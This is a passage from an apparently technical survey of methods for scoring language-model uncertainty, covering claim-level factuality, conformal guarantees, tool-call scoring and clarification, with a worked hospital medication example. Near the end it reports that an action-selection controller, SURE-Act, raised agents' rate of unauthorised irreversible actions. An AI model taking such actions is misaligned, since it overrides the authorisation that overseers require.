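Changing a question can reveal some errors that repeating it can't. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tried ten paraphrases of each, with different instructions and sampling settings. At least one variation produced the right answer in 62% of cases, while in 36% the model stayed wrong throughout and never expressed doubt. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited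 the model to admit uncertainty, mostly because it then expressed doubt at least once.

Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense. Persistent errors are also a wider class than the self-consistent errors of Tan and colleagues, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time, which semantic entropy would catch. Seven detectors based on various kinds of uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors on average, about the same share as they missed among the other confident errors. They missed an average of 50% of the few persistent errors that remained after the invitation to admit uncertainty. Results differed widely between detectors in both cases.

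A second model can help because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the internal states of both the answering model and a second model. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding the second model's states raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Unlike semantic entropy, this method requires training on answers marked right or wrong.

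*Semantic Energy* (2025) instead uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between the tokens' scores, so the raw scores may contain information about the model's knowledge that the probabilities lack. According to Liu, using logits raised AUROC by 13% over semantic entropy when all samples had the same meaning.

The hospital's most direct check on "M" is the arthritis clinic's file, which is outside the model. The assistant would have to consult that file even when semantic entropy is 0.

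### Answers with many claims

Semantic entropy works best when an answer makes a single point. If the assistant writes its twelve-claim summary ten times, the versions will probably differ somewhere, perhaps in whether they mention an old allergy. A strict grouping rule would put each summary in its own group, giving 2.30 nats even if all ten agree on the methotrexate. A looser rule might group them all together even if two list the wrong interval. Either way, the doctor gets one number that doesn't show which claim to check.

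Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model rewriting a sentence in a biography may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. The samples then differ because the model picked different facts, all of which may be true. Comparing meanings is useful only if every sample answers the same question, so the researchers first split the text into claims and wrote questions for each one.

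## Scoring the claims in a long answer

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for scoring single claims into three stages. A program splits the answer into claims, scores each one, and combines the scores if someone wants a single number for the whole answer.

### Splitting the answer

A language model usually splits the answer, with instructions to write claims that a reader can understand without the rest of the text. If the hospital assistant writes "She takes methotrexate 15 mg once a week for rheumatoid arthritis", the splitter might return four claims, covering the drug, the dose, the interval and the reason. No rule fixes how small a claim should be. Fan and colleagues mention a claim that someone was born "in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which still combines a date and a place. The answers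 that Bouchard and colleagues studied had about 25 claims each, or five per sentence.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the original answer, and another 13 were accurate, but a reader needed the surrounding text to understand them. The splitter had also left out three claims.

These errors are few, but lost context can cause mistakes in the next stage. Suppose the splitter returns "She takes it once a week", where "it" means methotrexate. Other summaries may seem to support this claim because they say the patient takes folic acid once a week, even if they list methotrexate as daily. Hospital notes full of abbreviations may also be harder to split than the tidy prose used in the check, which was about people, chemical elements and mountains.

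### Token probabilities within a claim

Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only the original answer and its token probabilities. For each word in the claim, the program collects the alternatives that the model could have written at that point. An entailment model then sorts them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The score for the word is

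(probability of options that keep the meaning) ÷ (probability of options that keep or contradict it).

The claim's score is the product of the scores of its words. In the earlier example, the three wordings of the weekly dose all mean the same thing, so the score is 1. When the model generated "daily" with probability 0.55 and the alternative was "weekly" with probability 0.45, the score is 0.55. Claim-conditioned probability therefore ranks the two cases correctly, unlike the worst-token score.

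The improvement has been small in practice. When Fan and colleagues tested the method on five open models, its average AUROC was 0.65 on biographies, compared with 0.64 for the highest token entropy in the claim. On LongFact, a set of questions about many topics, the method averaged 0.53, close to chance.

### Support from other answers

Another approach has the model write the whole answer several more times and measures how many of the new versions support each claim. LUQ, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, does this for sentences, and its variant LUQ-atomic does it for claims. The confidence in a claim s is

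c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, s),

where y₁ to yₘ are the new answers and η is a number between 0 and 1 for how well an answer supports the claim.

The choice of η matters when some answers don't mention the subject of the claim. Suppose the assistant writes ten new summaries. Six say that the patient takes methotrexate weekly, one says daily, and three omit the frequency. If η is the probability that a summary implies the claim, "weekly" scores about 0.6 and "daily" about 0.1. If η is the probability that a summary does not contradict the claim, the three summaries that omit the frequency count as support for both claims, and the scores rise to about 0.9 and 0.4.

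LUQ divides the probability of entailment by the combined probability of entailment and contradiction. When a summary doesn't mention a claim, both probabilities are tiny, so the result can be anything between 0 and 1. "Weekly" could then score anything from 0.6 to 0.9. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment did better than the other two versions in all ten of their tests. A likely reason is that models leave an invented detail out of most of their other answers, so a claim's absence from those answers is evidence against it. But a true detail the model rarely mentions, such as an old allergy, scores as low as an invented one.

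In 2024, Jiang and colleagues proposed a method that also considers which other claims appear in the same answers as a given claim. The method collects the distinct claims from all the answers and builds a network that links each claim to every answer that implies it. Counting a claim's links gives the same result as counting the answers that support it. Closeness centrality instead gives a claim a higher score when fewer links separate it from everything else in the network. If two claims each appear in only one answer, the one whose answer otherwise contains widely shared claims gets the higher score.

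Zhao and colleagues use a similar network for long answers in their SeSE method. They tested it on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. SeSE had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86, compared with 0.52–0.68 for the confidence that the models stated when asked. Newer models still make many false claims in long answers, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to which claims are false.

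All these methods measure agreement, so they miss consistent errors just as semantic entropy does.

### Turning claims into questions

Long-form semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed for biographies, tests each claim separately from the text it appeared in. A language model writes a question that the claim answers, such as "How often does the patient take methotrexate?" The model that wrote the text then answers the question several times, and the method computes the semantic entropy of those answers.

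Leaving out the original text matters because a model tends to keep a long answer consistent with its earlier mistakes. IUQ (interrogative uncertainty quantification), the method of Fan and colleagues, combines such questions with support from other answers. The model answers up to three questions about each claim. It then estimates how far these short answers contradict that claim and earlier ones. Contradictions raise the uncertainty of the claim and of those that follow, with less effect on more distant claims.

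On biographies by six models, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.833 for support from other answers alone. Most of the gain came from the questions, which raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.849 in a further test on four models. Passing doubt on to later claims raised it to 0.856. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. For 485 long answers, GPT-4o had to write 61,161 short ones.

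### Comparing the scorers

Bouchard and colleagues compared most of these approaches on the same answers. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote biographies of 500 people and facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each request, a model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models, using the best version of each scorer for each model and dataset.

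| Scorer | Claims in biographies | Claims in science and geography | Sentences in biographies | Sentences in science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from other answers | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Graph centrality | 0.77 | 0.69 | not tested | not tested |
| Support from the most similar sentence in each answer | not tested | not tested | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Consistency of answers to questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
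| Confidence stated by the model | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Simple support from other answers had the highest AUROC for claims in three of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Graph methods led in the other seven, but by no more than 0.01. The comparison also favoured graph centrality, because it kept the best of five versions of that approach and the best of only three versions of simple support.

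Simple support also requires less computation. For an answer with 25 claims and ten new versions, it takes 250 entailment comparisons and 11 further calls to a language model. The graph method takes about 750 comparisons and 31 calls, and the question method takes about 175 calls. Five new versions are usually enough, since adding more raised the AUROC by less than 0.01.

Scores for claims were better than scores for sentences. One reason is that a sentence can mix true and false claims. The markers accepted 65–79% of the claims in biographies, depending on the model, but only 35–53% of the sentences. The comparison isn't exact, because Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims before scoring but kept all the sentences.

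The question method did badly because many small claims don't lead to a good question. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, "What was her profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so a model can answer inconsistently without being wrong. "Was she an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger units that contained several small claims. The method would suit the methotrexate interval, since a patient has only one correct interval.

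Bakman and colleagues found questions more helpful, but in a different comparison. They took scoring methods designed for short answers and applied them to claims. The methods worked better with a question written for the claim than with the original request, and better still when the model answered that question afresh. Questions can therefore improve a method that would otherwise compare a single claim with a request for a whole biography, even if simply checking whether other answers support the claim works better.

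Like semantic entropy, support scores are not probabilities. In the biographies, plain entailment had an expected calibration error of 0.10–0.15. The marks in such studies also contain errors. When GPT-4o re-marked a sample of the claims, it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash's original marks on 89–92% of them.

### Splitting fewer sentences

Splitting every sentence and checking every claim takes time, so *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) splits only some sentences. An entailment model first compares each sentence with the other answers. If they clearly support or contradict it, the sentence keeps a single score. If the main verdict is "neutral", the method splits the sentence into claims when the probabilities of support and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, and otherwise skips the sentence as irrelevant.

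On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, AGSC's uncertainty score for the whole answer correlated at −0.71 with the share of true claims, compared with −0.57 for LUQ-atomic. It also took about 60% less time. But skipping neutral sentences is risky in a hospital. Luo and colleagues warn that a general-purpose entailment model may classify a subtle medical contradiction as neutral, so AGSC would skip a false statement. A detail the assistant invents in only one summary could also look neutral, because the other summaries don't mention it.

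### Removing doubtful claims

Once each claim has a score, a program can delete the doubtful ones and have a language model rewrite the answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues tried this on biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%.

The program deleted more true claims than false ones in making this gain. Of every 100 claims in the original answers, 72 were true. The program kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it deleted about 27 true claims and 23 false ones. The rewritten answer also looks more certain than the original and doesn't show the reader where the doubts were, so Bouchard and colleagues' software reports the deleted claims and their scores with the new answer. For the hospital, highlighting a doubtful claim would usually be safer than deleting it, because the doctor could then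 look it up.

A model can also learn to score its own claims as it writes. CURE, the training method in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), teaches a model to list the claims it might make, state its confidence in each, and write its answer from the claims that score above a threshold. One stage of training uses pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence levels, and teaches the model to prefer the output whose confidence better fits the facts. A later stage rewards true claims without adjusting the parts of the output that express confidence.

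On FactBench, a set of questions from real users, the confidences stated by the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the original model's token probabilities. When Liu and Wang rewarded truth and good confidence together instead of in separate stages, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9, because most claims were true by then and high confidence nearly always earned a reward. CURE didn't improve discrimination on biographies, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the original model's was 0.69, although the share of true claims rose from 46% to 66%.

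### Why one number for the answer misleads

Suppose an answer contains twenty claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The product of these probabilities, 0.95²⁰ or about 36%, is the chance that all twenty claims are true. Their average, 95%, is the chance that a claim picked at random is true, so it applies to a doctor who acts on only one of them. The same answer can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on which score is reported.

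The average can also hide one very doubtful claim, as in the earlier twelve-claim summary, and it doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake would do.

Multiplying the scores gives the probability that every claim is true only if errors are independent, and a single misreading of the family doctor's letter could make several claims false at once. When each of the twenty claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true would be 95% if they were always true or false together, but 0 if every answer contained exactly one false claim, in a random position. Scores for separate claims are therefore not enough to work out the probability that the whole answer is correct.

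Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways of combining claim scores. The plain average did best overall, while using the lowest score in the answer reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10–0.17. However, they measured accuracy as the share of true claims in the answer, which is itself an average, so the test favoured averaging. They suggest the lowest score may be better for flagging any claim that could be unsupported.

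AGSC uses a weighted average in which topics that take up more of the answer count for more. This reduces the influence of stray remarks, but in a summary mostly about a broken hip, it would also reduce the influence of the one sentence about methotrexate.

### Conformal factuality

Conformal factuality turns claim scores into a guarantee about the whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this by deleting claims until what remains is probably all true. The hospital could apply the method as follows:

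1. Doctors mark every claim in 99 of the assistant's summaries as true or false.
2. For each summary, a program finds the lowest threshold that is safe, meaning that deleting all claims with confidence below it, or below any higher threshold, leaves only true claims.
3. The program sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, it takes the 90th.
4. In each new summary, the program deletes every claim whose confidence is below that threshold.

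If the new summary comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order. The chosen threshold therefore has at least a 90% chance of being high enough. If the scores are poor, the program has to delete more claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers by GPT-4. It kept most of the claims and raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on maths problems.

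The guarantee is about whether a summary contains any false claim, so one false claim counts as a failure just as ten do. A limit on the share of false claims would be much weaker. If 60% of twelve-claim summaries contained one false claim each and the rest contained none, only 5% of claims would be false. A hospital told that summaries are "95% factual" needs to know whether that means 95% of claims are true or 95% of summaries have no false claims.

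As with other conformal methods, the guarantee is an average over prompts, so the failures could all fall on patients with complicated drug lists. It also isn't specific to the claim that the doctor uses.

A claim counts as "true" if the people or programs marking the summaries accepted it. If the doctors who marked the 99 summaries had also read "M" as "morning", claims based on that misreading would count as true under the guarantee.

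### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting claims one by one can leave a text that is true but misleading. Suppose the assistant's summary says that the patient took methotrexate 15 mg once a week until March, and that the clinic then stopped it because of liver damage. If the splitter drops "until March" from the first statement, the claim "She took methotrexate 15 mg once a week" may score high and stay in the summary. If the statement about liver damage scores low, the program deletes it, and a doctor who reads the result might restart the drug. The summary still counts as a success under conformal factuality because every remaining claim is true.

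In a chain of reasoning, a later step can also become meaningless when the program removes a step it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps which claims follow from which and keeps a claim only if the claims that support it are also kept. It also extends the guarantee to the coherence of the remaining argument.

In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) leave the text of each answer intact. Their method estimates the chance that each claim is true if all the earlier ones are, then multiplies these estimates to get a total score for the answer. It samples from the model's possible answers, accepts only those that score above a threshold, and can decline to answer.

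This product is valid even if the errors are dependent. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that three claims are all true is P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two). If the assistant has written that the patient takes 15 mg daily, the later claim that she takes 105 mg a week follows by arithmetic, so it adds no risk and should score close to 1.

Claim scores are rarely accurate enough for their product to be a true probability, so Emmenegger and colleagues set the threshold using marked answers. The method limits the average of a loss the user chooses, such as the chance of any false claim or the share of claims that are false. In tests on biographies and maths problems, it gave more useful answers than deleting claims did, at the same level of guarantee. The advantage was largest where claims depended strongly on each other.

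### Omissions

Suppose the assistant's summary leaves out the warning that the patient must not take methotrexate daily. Scoring each claim would not detect the omission, because every claim in the summary could be true and well supported while the most important fact is missing. An omission can do as much harm as a false claim, because a doctor who sees no warning may assume there is nothing to worry about.

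Methods that delete claims create omissions of their own. Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct, so it can always meet its target by deleting every claim. A hospital that judged the assistant only by the share of its claims that were true would reward it for saying less.

To detect omissions, an evaluator needs to know what a good answer should contain. Liu and Wang measured recall, the share of expected claims that an answer includes, using a benchmark that lists those claims. Raising the confidence threshold made answers more accurate but lowered recall. With a suitable setting, CURE did better than the original model on both accuracy and recall, so reducing false claims doesn't always increase omissions.

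Sampling more answers can reveal some claims that are missing from the original. The graph method collects claims from every version of an answer, so it can find a warning that appears in seven of ten new summaries but not in the one the doctor received. Bouchard and colleagues note that answers rebuilt from this larger pool cover more content. However, resampling cannot reveal a missing warning if the assistant never writes it.

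The hospital could also list required statements, such as the dosing interval for every drug that patients take weekly. A program could then check whether the claim "The summary gives the methotrexate interval" is true of each summary. This would let the program score omissions, but only those that someone anticipated.

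## Scoring an action before it is carried out

An order takes effect once the assistant submits it, so it is most useful to score the order beforehand. Agents usually act through tool calls (or function calls), which are short structured texts that name a function and give values for its arguments. Software reads the text and runs the function.

In the invented case, the correct order and a dangerous one might differ in a single argument:

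| Argument | Correct order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Patient number | 40718 | 40718 |
| Drug | methotrexate | methotrexate |
| Dose in mg | 15 | 15 |
| Days between doses | 7 | 1 |
| Reason | rheumatoid arthritis | rheumatoid arthritis |

Four of the five arguments in the wrong order are right, but the patient would still get seven times her weekly dose.

### When two calls are the same action

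Two calls are the same action if they have the same effect, regardless of their text. An order that lists the dose before the drug has the same effect as one that lists the drug first. The two orders in the table differ by one character but have very different effects. Identical text can also have different effects. If the assistant's order goes through but the confirmation is delayed, sending the same order again could give the patient a double dose.

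Semantic entropy needs a rule for grouping samples. Entailment models work for sentences but do badly on function calls. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy on calls by Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.60 with an entailment model and 0.75 with exact text matching.

Exact matching is too strict because it counts two calls as different even when only their spacing or argument order differs. Comparing syntax trees avoids this. A parser breaks each call into the function's name and its pairs of argument names and values, and two calls match if they have the same function name and the same pairs, in any order.

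This rule still treats two calls with the same effect as different if they express a value differently, such as "weekly" and "every 7 days", or word the reason differently. A hospital could convert every interval to days before comparing the calls, and ignore the reason.

### Token scores and sampling on function calls

Ye and colleagues tested these scores on 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which pairs each request with one or more functions for answering it. In 400 of the requests, the model had to call the only function available. Of the rest, 200 required choosing one function from several, 200 required calling one function several times, and 200 required both.

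For each request, eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters each wrote one answer by always taking the most likely token, and ten more by random sampling. A program marked the first answer as right if its syntax tree matched a reference. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models. Its last column also includes calls that the models made when the available function could not satisfy the request, all of which were errors.

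| Score | All four kinds of request | With impossible requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Summed surprisal, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average surprisal | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Highest surprisal of any token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, exact text | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, syntax trees | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

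Summed surprisal is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the same single-answer score that Aichberger and colleagues found competitive on ordinary questions. Here it did at least as well as semantic entropy, which needs ten extra samples. Its lead over the syntax-tree version was statistically significant only when the test included impossible requests as well as answerable ones.

Ye and colleagues pooled the four kinds of request because an agent in use would normally apply one threshold to all its calls. Average surprisal was within about 0.02 of summed surprisal on each kind of request separately, but did worse than the sum on the pooled requests. A likely reason is that an answer with several calls has more places to go wrong, and dividing by length hides this.

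Sampling helps less with calls than with prose because models write calls with much more certainty. The average token probability was 0.97 for calls and 0.71 for answers to ordinary questions, and the samples formed an average of 3.4 groups for calls and 6.4 for answers. In one incorrect call, a model added an argument that the request didn't require, and its samples repeated the mistake, differing only in details such as the style of quotation mark.

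The wrong methotrexate order shows why a single answer can be more informative than ten samples. Suppose the order has 40 tokens, and the model gives the "1" for the interval a probability of 0.95 and every other token 0.999. There is about a 60% chance that all ten samples contain the "1", in which case semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for a correct order. The summed surprisal is 0.09, compared with 0.04 if the model had been equally sure of every token. This small difference is enough to rank the wrong order as more uncertain than the correct one. Consistent with this, sampling 30 answers instead of ten, or sampling more randomly, made semantic entropy with syntax trees perform as well as summed surprisal on the answerable requests, but both still needed at least ten samples.

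### What the two adaptations improve

Grouping by syntax tree raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74 on the combined requests, and it improved on exact matching in eight of the ten sets of requests. The gains were modest, and most were not statistically significant with only eight models.

The other adaptation leaves out tokens that the format dictates. Suppose a model is almost certain of every value in a correct order but assigns a probability of 0.5 each to single and double quotation marks around the drug's name. That token alone adds 0.69 to the summed surprisal, so the correct order gets a far higher score than the wrong one, which scored 0.09. Ye and colleagues therefore count only tokens where a different choice could change the action. These include the first token, which decides whether the model makes a call at all, the tokens that select a function or an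 argument, the values, and the punctuation that ends a list of arguments or starts another call. For one model, Ministral 8B, about 54% of output tokens qualified.

The average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but a paired test across the models showed no reliable improvement in ranking. Calibration error fell more clearly, from 0.147 to 0.091. The restricted score would therefore be a better basis for stating a probability of error, although the highest surprisal of any token, with the same restriction, had an even lower calibration error of 0.053.

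An agent can use such a score to hold back its most doubtful calls. When the agent withheld the 30% of answers with the highest restricted score, accuracy on the hardest kind of request rose from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 answers, the agent would withhold about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones, and let about 10 wrong ones through. That may be acceptable for restaurant bookings, but a hospital could not rely on it as its only check on medication orders.

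This experiment used small models and standalone requests. Users who can't see token probabilities would have to rely on samples. For them, the share of samples in the largest group did nearly as well as semantic entropy.

### Scoring arguments and choosing a question

A score for the whole order doesn't show the doctor which argument to check. The assistant could score each argument separately by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its value. In the example, the interval would score 0.95 and each of the other arguments close to 1.

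When the doctor's request leaves an argument open, the assistant can ask about it. SAGE-Agent, the system that Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, chooses the question that would most increase the chance of making the right call. Suppose the doctor writes "restart her methotrexate as before", and the assistant considers four orders with these invented probabilities:

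| | Tablets | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10 mg | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Without asking, the assistant's best choice is 15 mg in tablets, which is right with a probability of 0.40. If it asks about the dose, it can choose the likelier form for whichever dose the doctor names. The probability of a correct order becomes 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, a gain of 0.30. Asking about tablets or injection gives 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, a gain of 0.20, so the assistant should ask about the dose. In general, if the possible answers to a question q divide the candidate calls c into groups C₁ to C_M, and π(c) is the probability of c, the value of the question is

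EVPI(q) = Σₘ max π(c) within Cₘ − max π(c) over all calls.

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. Other systems use expected information gain, the expected fall in entropy over the candidates. In this example, the dose question scores higher on both measures, with an information gain of 0.69 nats compared with 0.61 for the other question.

SAGE-Agent penalizes a question for each time it has already asked about the same argument, and stops asking when the best remaining question adds too little. Suri and colleagues found that this penalty reduced the number of questions by 18–27%, with little effect on accuracy, in simulated conversations about documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of the tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task, compared with 55.7% and 2.56 for the best rival system.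 SAGE-Agent also asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete.

The system calculates a candidate's score, π(c), by multiplying the values assigned to its arguments, without using the model's token probabilities. An argument the model has filled in counts as 1, while a blank one counts as 1/k if k values are possible, or as a tiny number if the possibilities are endless. Suri and colleagues designed it this way to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts. But if the assistant has read "M" as "morning" and filled in an interval of one day, the order scores 1 and the assistant sends it without asking a question. A system for hospital orders would also need to score the filled-in values.

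SAGE-Agent also treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so it gives a doubtful dose the same attention as a doubtful file name. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the expected benefit of a question, which depends on the stakes, with the effort it demands from the user. This would let the assistant ask about a methotrexate interval even when it is fairly sure, and guess the format of a letter without asking.

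A model can also learn to ask informative questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write questions. Its reward was how much the answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal, or 0 if it chose not to ask. The simulated user revealed information only in response to specific questions, because otherwise vague questions would have been rewarded too.

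Across five different agents, the trained model raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. When the reward was instead a language model's rating of each question, the trained model lowered the agent's success rate on airline tasks to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without a question-writing model. However, this system asks its question after a tool call has returned a result. That works for a failed database search, but it is too late for an order the hospital has already carried out.

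### Robots that ask for help

A threshold for asking can also come with a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed an early example called KnowNo. A person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo decides whether to ask as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
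2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability of each letter.
3. Conformal prediction keeps every option above a cut-off that the developers set using 400 earlier situations with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Scoring letters avoids the effect of length on sequence probability, because each letter is a single token however long the option it stands for. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25, and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl would stay in the set, and the robot would act without asking.

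Because the steps of a task depend on one another, Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model assigned to the correct action at any step. The cut-off calculated from these scores applies at every step, and the robot completes at least the chosen share of tasks. In their experiments, the robot needed 10–24% less human help than with the methods they compared it with.

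The guarantee requires new tasks to resemble the old ones and the person's answers to be correct. Like other conformal guarantees, it holds only on average, so the failures it allows could include putting a metal bowl in the microwave. If the robot confidently misreads a task, the set contains only one option and the robot doesn't ask the person.

Later work keeps the basic design. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, and also scores each mission by its worst step. Lin and colleagues describe other methods that extend conformal planning to changing environments, distinguish ambiguous instructions from difficult ones, or combine scores for single steps and whole trajectories in web agents.

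### Choosing between acting, searching and asking

When an order is in doubt, the assistant can look up the missing fact instead of asking a question. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared the alternatives from the same starting point to find out which works best. They saved the state of ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents, at 1,036 moments when an agent had to choose. They then made copies of each saved state, had the agent take a different kind of action for one turn in each copy, and let it finish the task as usual.

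The agent could ask the user, search without changing anything, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. Trying every available kind of action produced 3,115 outcomes. Each outcome's value was the task's success minus a penalty for the interaction and a penalty for critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorisation.

Liu and colleagues used these outcomes to train SURE-Act, a small model that chooses the kind of action an agent takes. They then compared 18 ways of choosing on families of tasks left out of training. The benchmark was always choosing the single kind of action that would have worked best overall.

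| Way of choosing | Average value relative to the best fixed action |
|---|---|
| SURE-Act | +0.009 |
| Stated confidence, weighed against cost | +0.002 |
| Agreement between samples | −0.007 |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Token entropy | −0.009 |
| Stated confidence | −0.011 |
| Always ask | −0.165 |
| Always make an irreversible change | −0.210 |

Only three of the 18 beat the benchmark. The benchmark relies on hindsight, which makes it hard to beat, but the results suggest that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to what an agent should do next. Choosing by agreement between samples did no better than always searching.

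SURE-Act's gains on complete tasks were small. With Qwen3 8B, it raised the benchmark's overall score by 0.034 on test tasks from the original collection and by 0.022 on 89 new task families. The gains on new families were 0.058 with a smaller model and 0.025 with a larger one, but the margins of error for the smaller model and Qwen3 8B included zero.

The improvement also depended on limiting how often SURE-Act intervened. When it controlled the agent throughout, it overrode 93% of decisions and lowered the score by 0.071. The successful version handed control back after suggesting the same kind of action three times in a row. Liu and colleagues could not show that this version did better than a fixed schedule with a similar number of interventions.

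Liu and colleagues describe the gains as an improvement in competence, not safety, because critical errors became more common in every evaluation where they reported them. A hospital should be wary of a controller that completes more tasks but also takes more unauthorised irreversible actions.

SURE-Act also failed to learn when to ask, doing so in only 0.4% of decisions. Each of 24 test pairs had one case where a missing fact was available in the environment and one where only the user knew it. SURE-Act ranked looking up the fact above asking in both cases, so it got none of the pairs right. In the hospital, it would search the records to find out which dose the doctor meant by "as before". The training outcomes were also unstable. When the team repeated the runs, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

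Training an agent to make such choices can also make its uncertainty scores less reliable. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 4B to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and saying it couldn't help. Rewarding correct decisions raised accuracy from 69% to 72%, but the share of wrong decisions that had low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. A check based on perplexity would therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

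Their remedy is to reward the model more when its perplexity is lower on correct decisions than on wrong ones. This raised accuracy to 81% and kept the perplexities of correct and wrong decisions further apart. Compared with ordinary training, it cut unjustified direct answers from 25% to 5% but raised hallucinated tool calls from 6% to 18%. Lin and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for the decision to call a tool and for the final answer, because a model can be overconfident about one and underconfident about the other, and the two errors have different consequences.

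### What the score misses

All these scores compare a call with the information the agent already has, so they can't show whether that information is true. Suppose a clerk has copied the family doctor's letter wrongly, and the hospital's record now lists methotrexate as daily. The assistant copies that interval into the order with a probability of 0.99, and every sample gives the same interval. Better calibration of the model wouldn't help, because the assistant copied the record correctly and the record is wrong.

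An error in an earlier lookup can have the same effect. If the assistant gets one digit of the patient number wrong, the database may return the record of another patient, who has leukaemia and takes methotrexate daily. Lin and colleagues warn that a plausible but wrong argument can produce a valid-looking result that the agent then treats as correct. The lookup changes nothing, so an agent that only scores calls with lasting effects would not score it. If the assistant then uses the wrong record to write an order for the right patient, the order may score as well as a correct one. To catch this, the assistant would have to score the lookup too, or check that the name and diagnosis in the record match the patient's.

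A correctly formed call may also be wrong for the plan. In the case of the five morning doses, no single order looks wrong, and if the tool accepts single doses, the order has no interval to check. Ten samples of the second morning's order would all match, and its summed surprisal could be close to 0. The Berkeley requests cannot test for this kind of error, because each stands alone and a call counts as right if it matches the reference. A checker needs both the record of Monday's dose and the weekly schedule to identify Tuesday's tablet as an overdose.

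## Why scores for single steps do not combine into a score for the task

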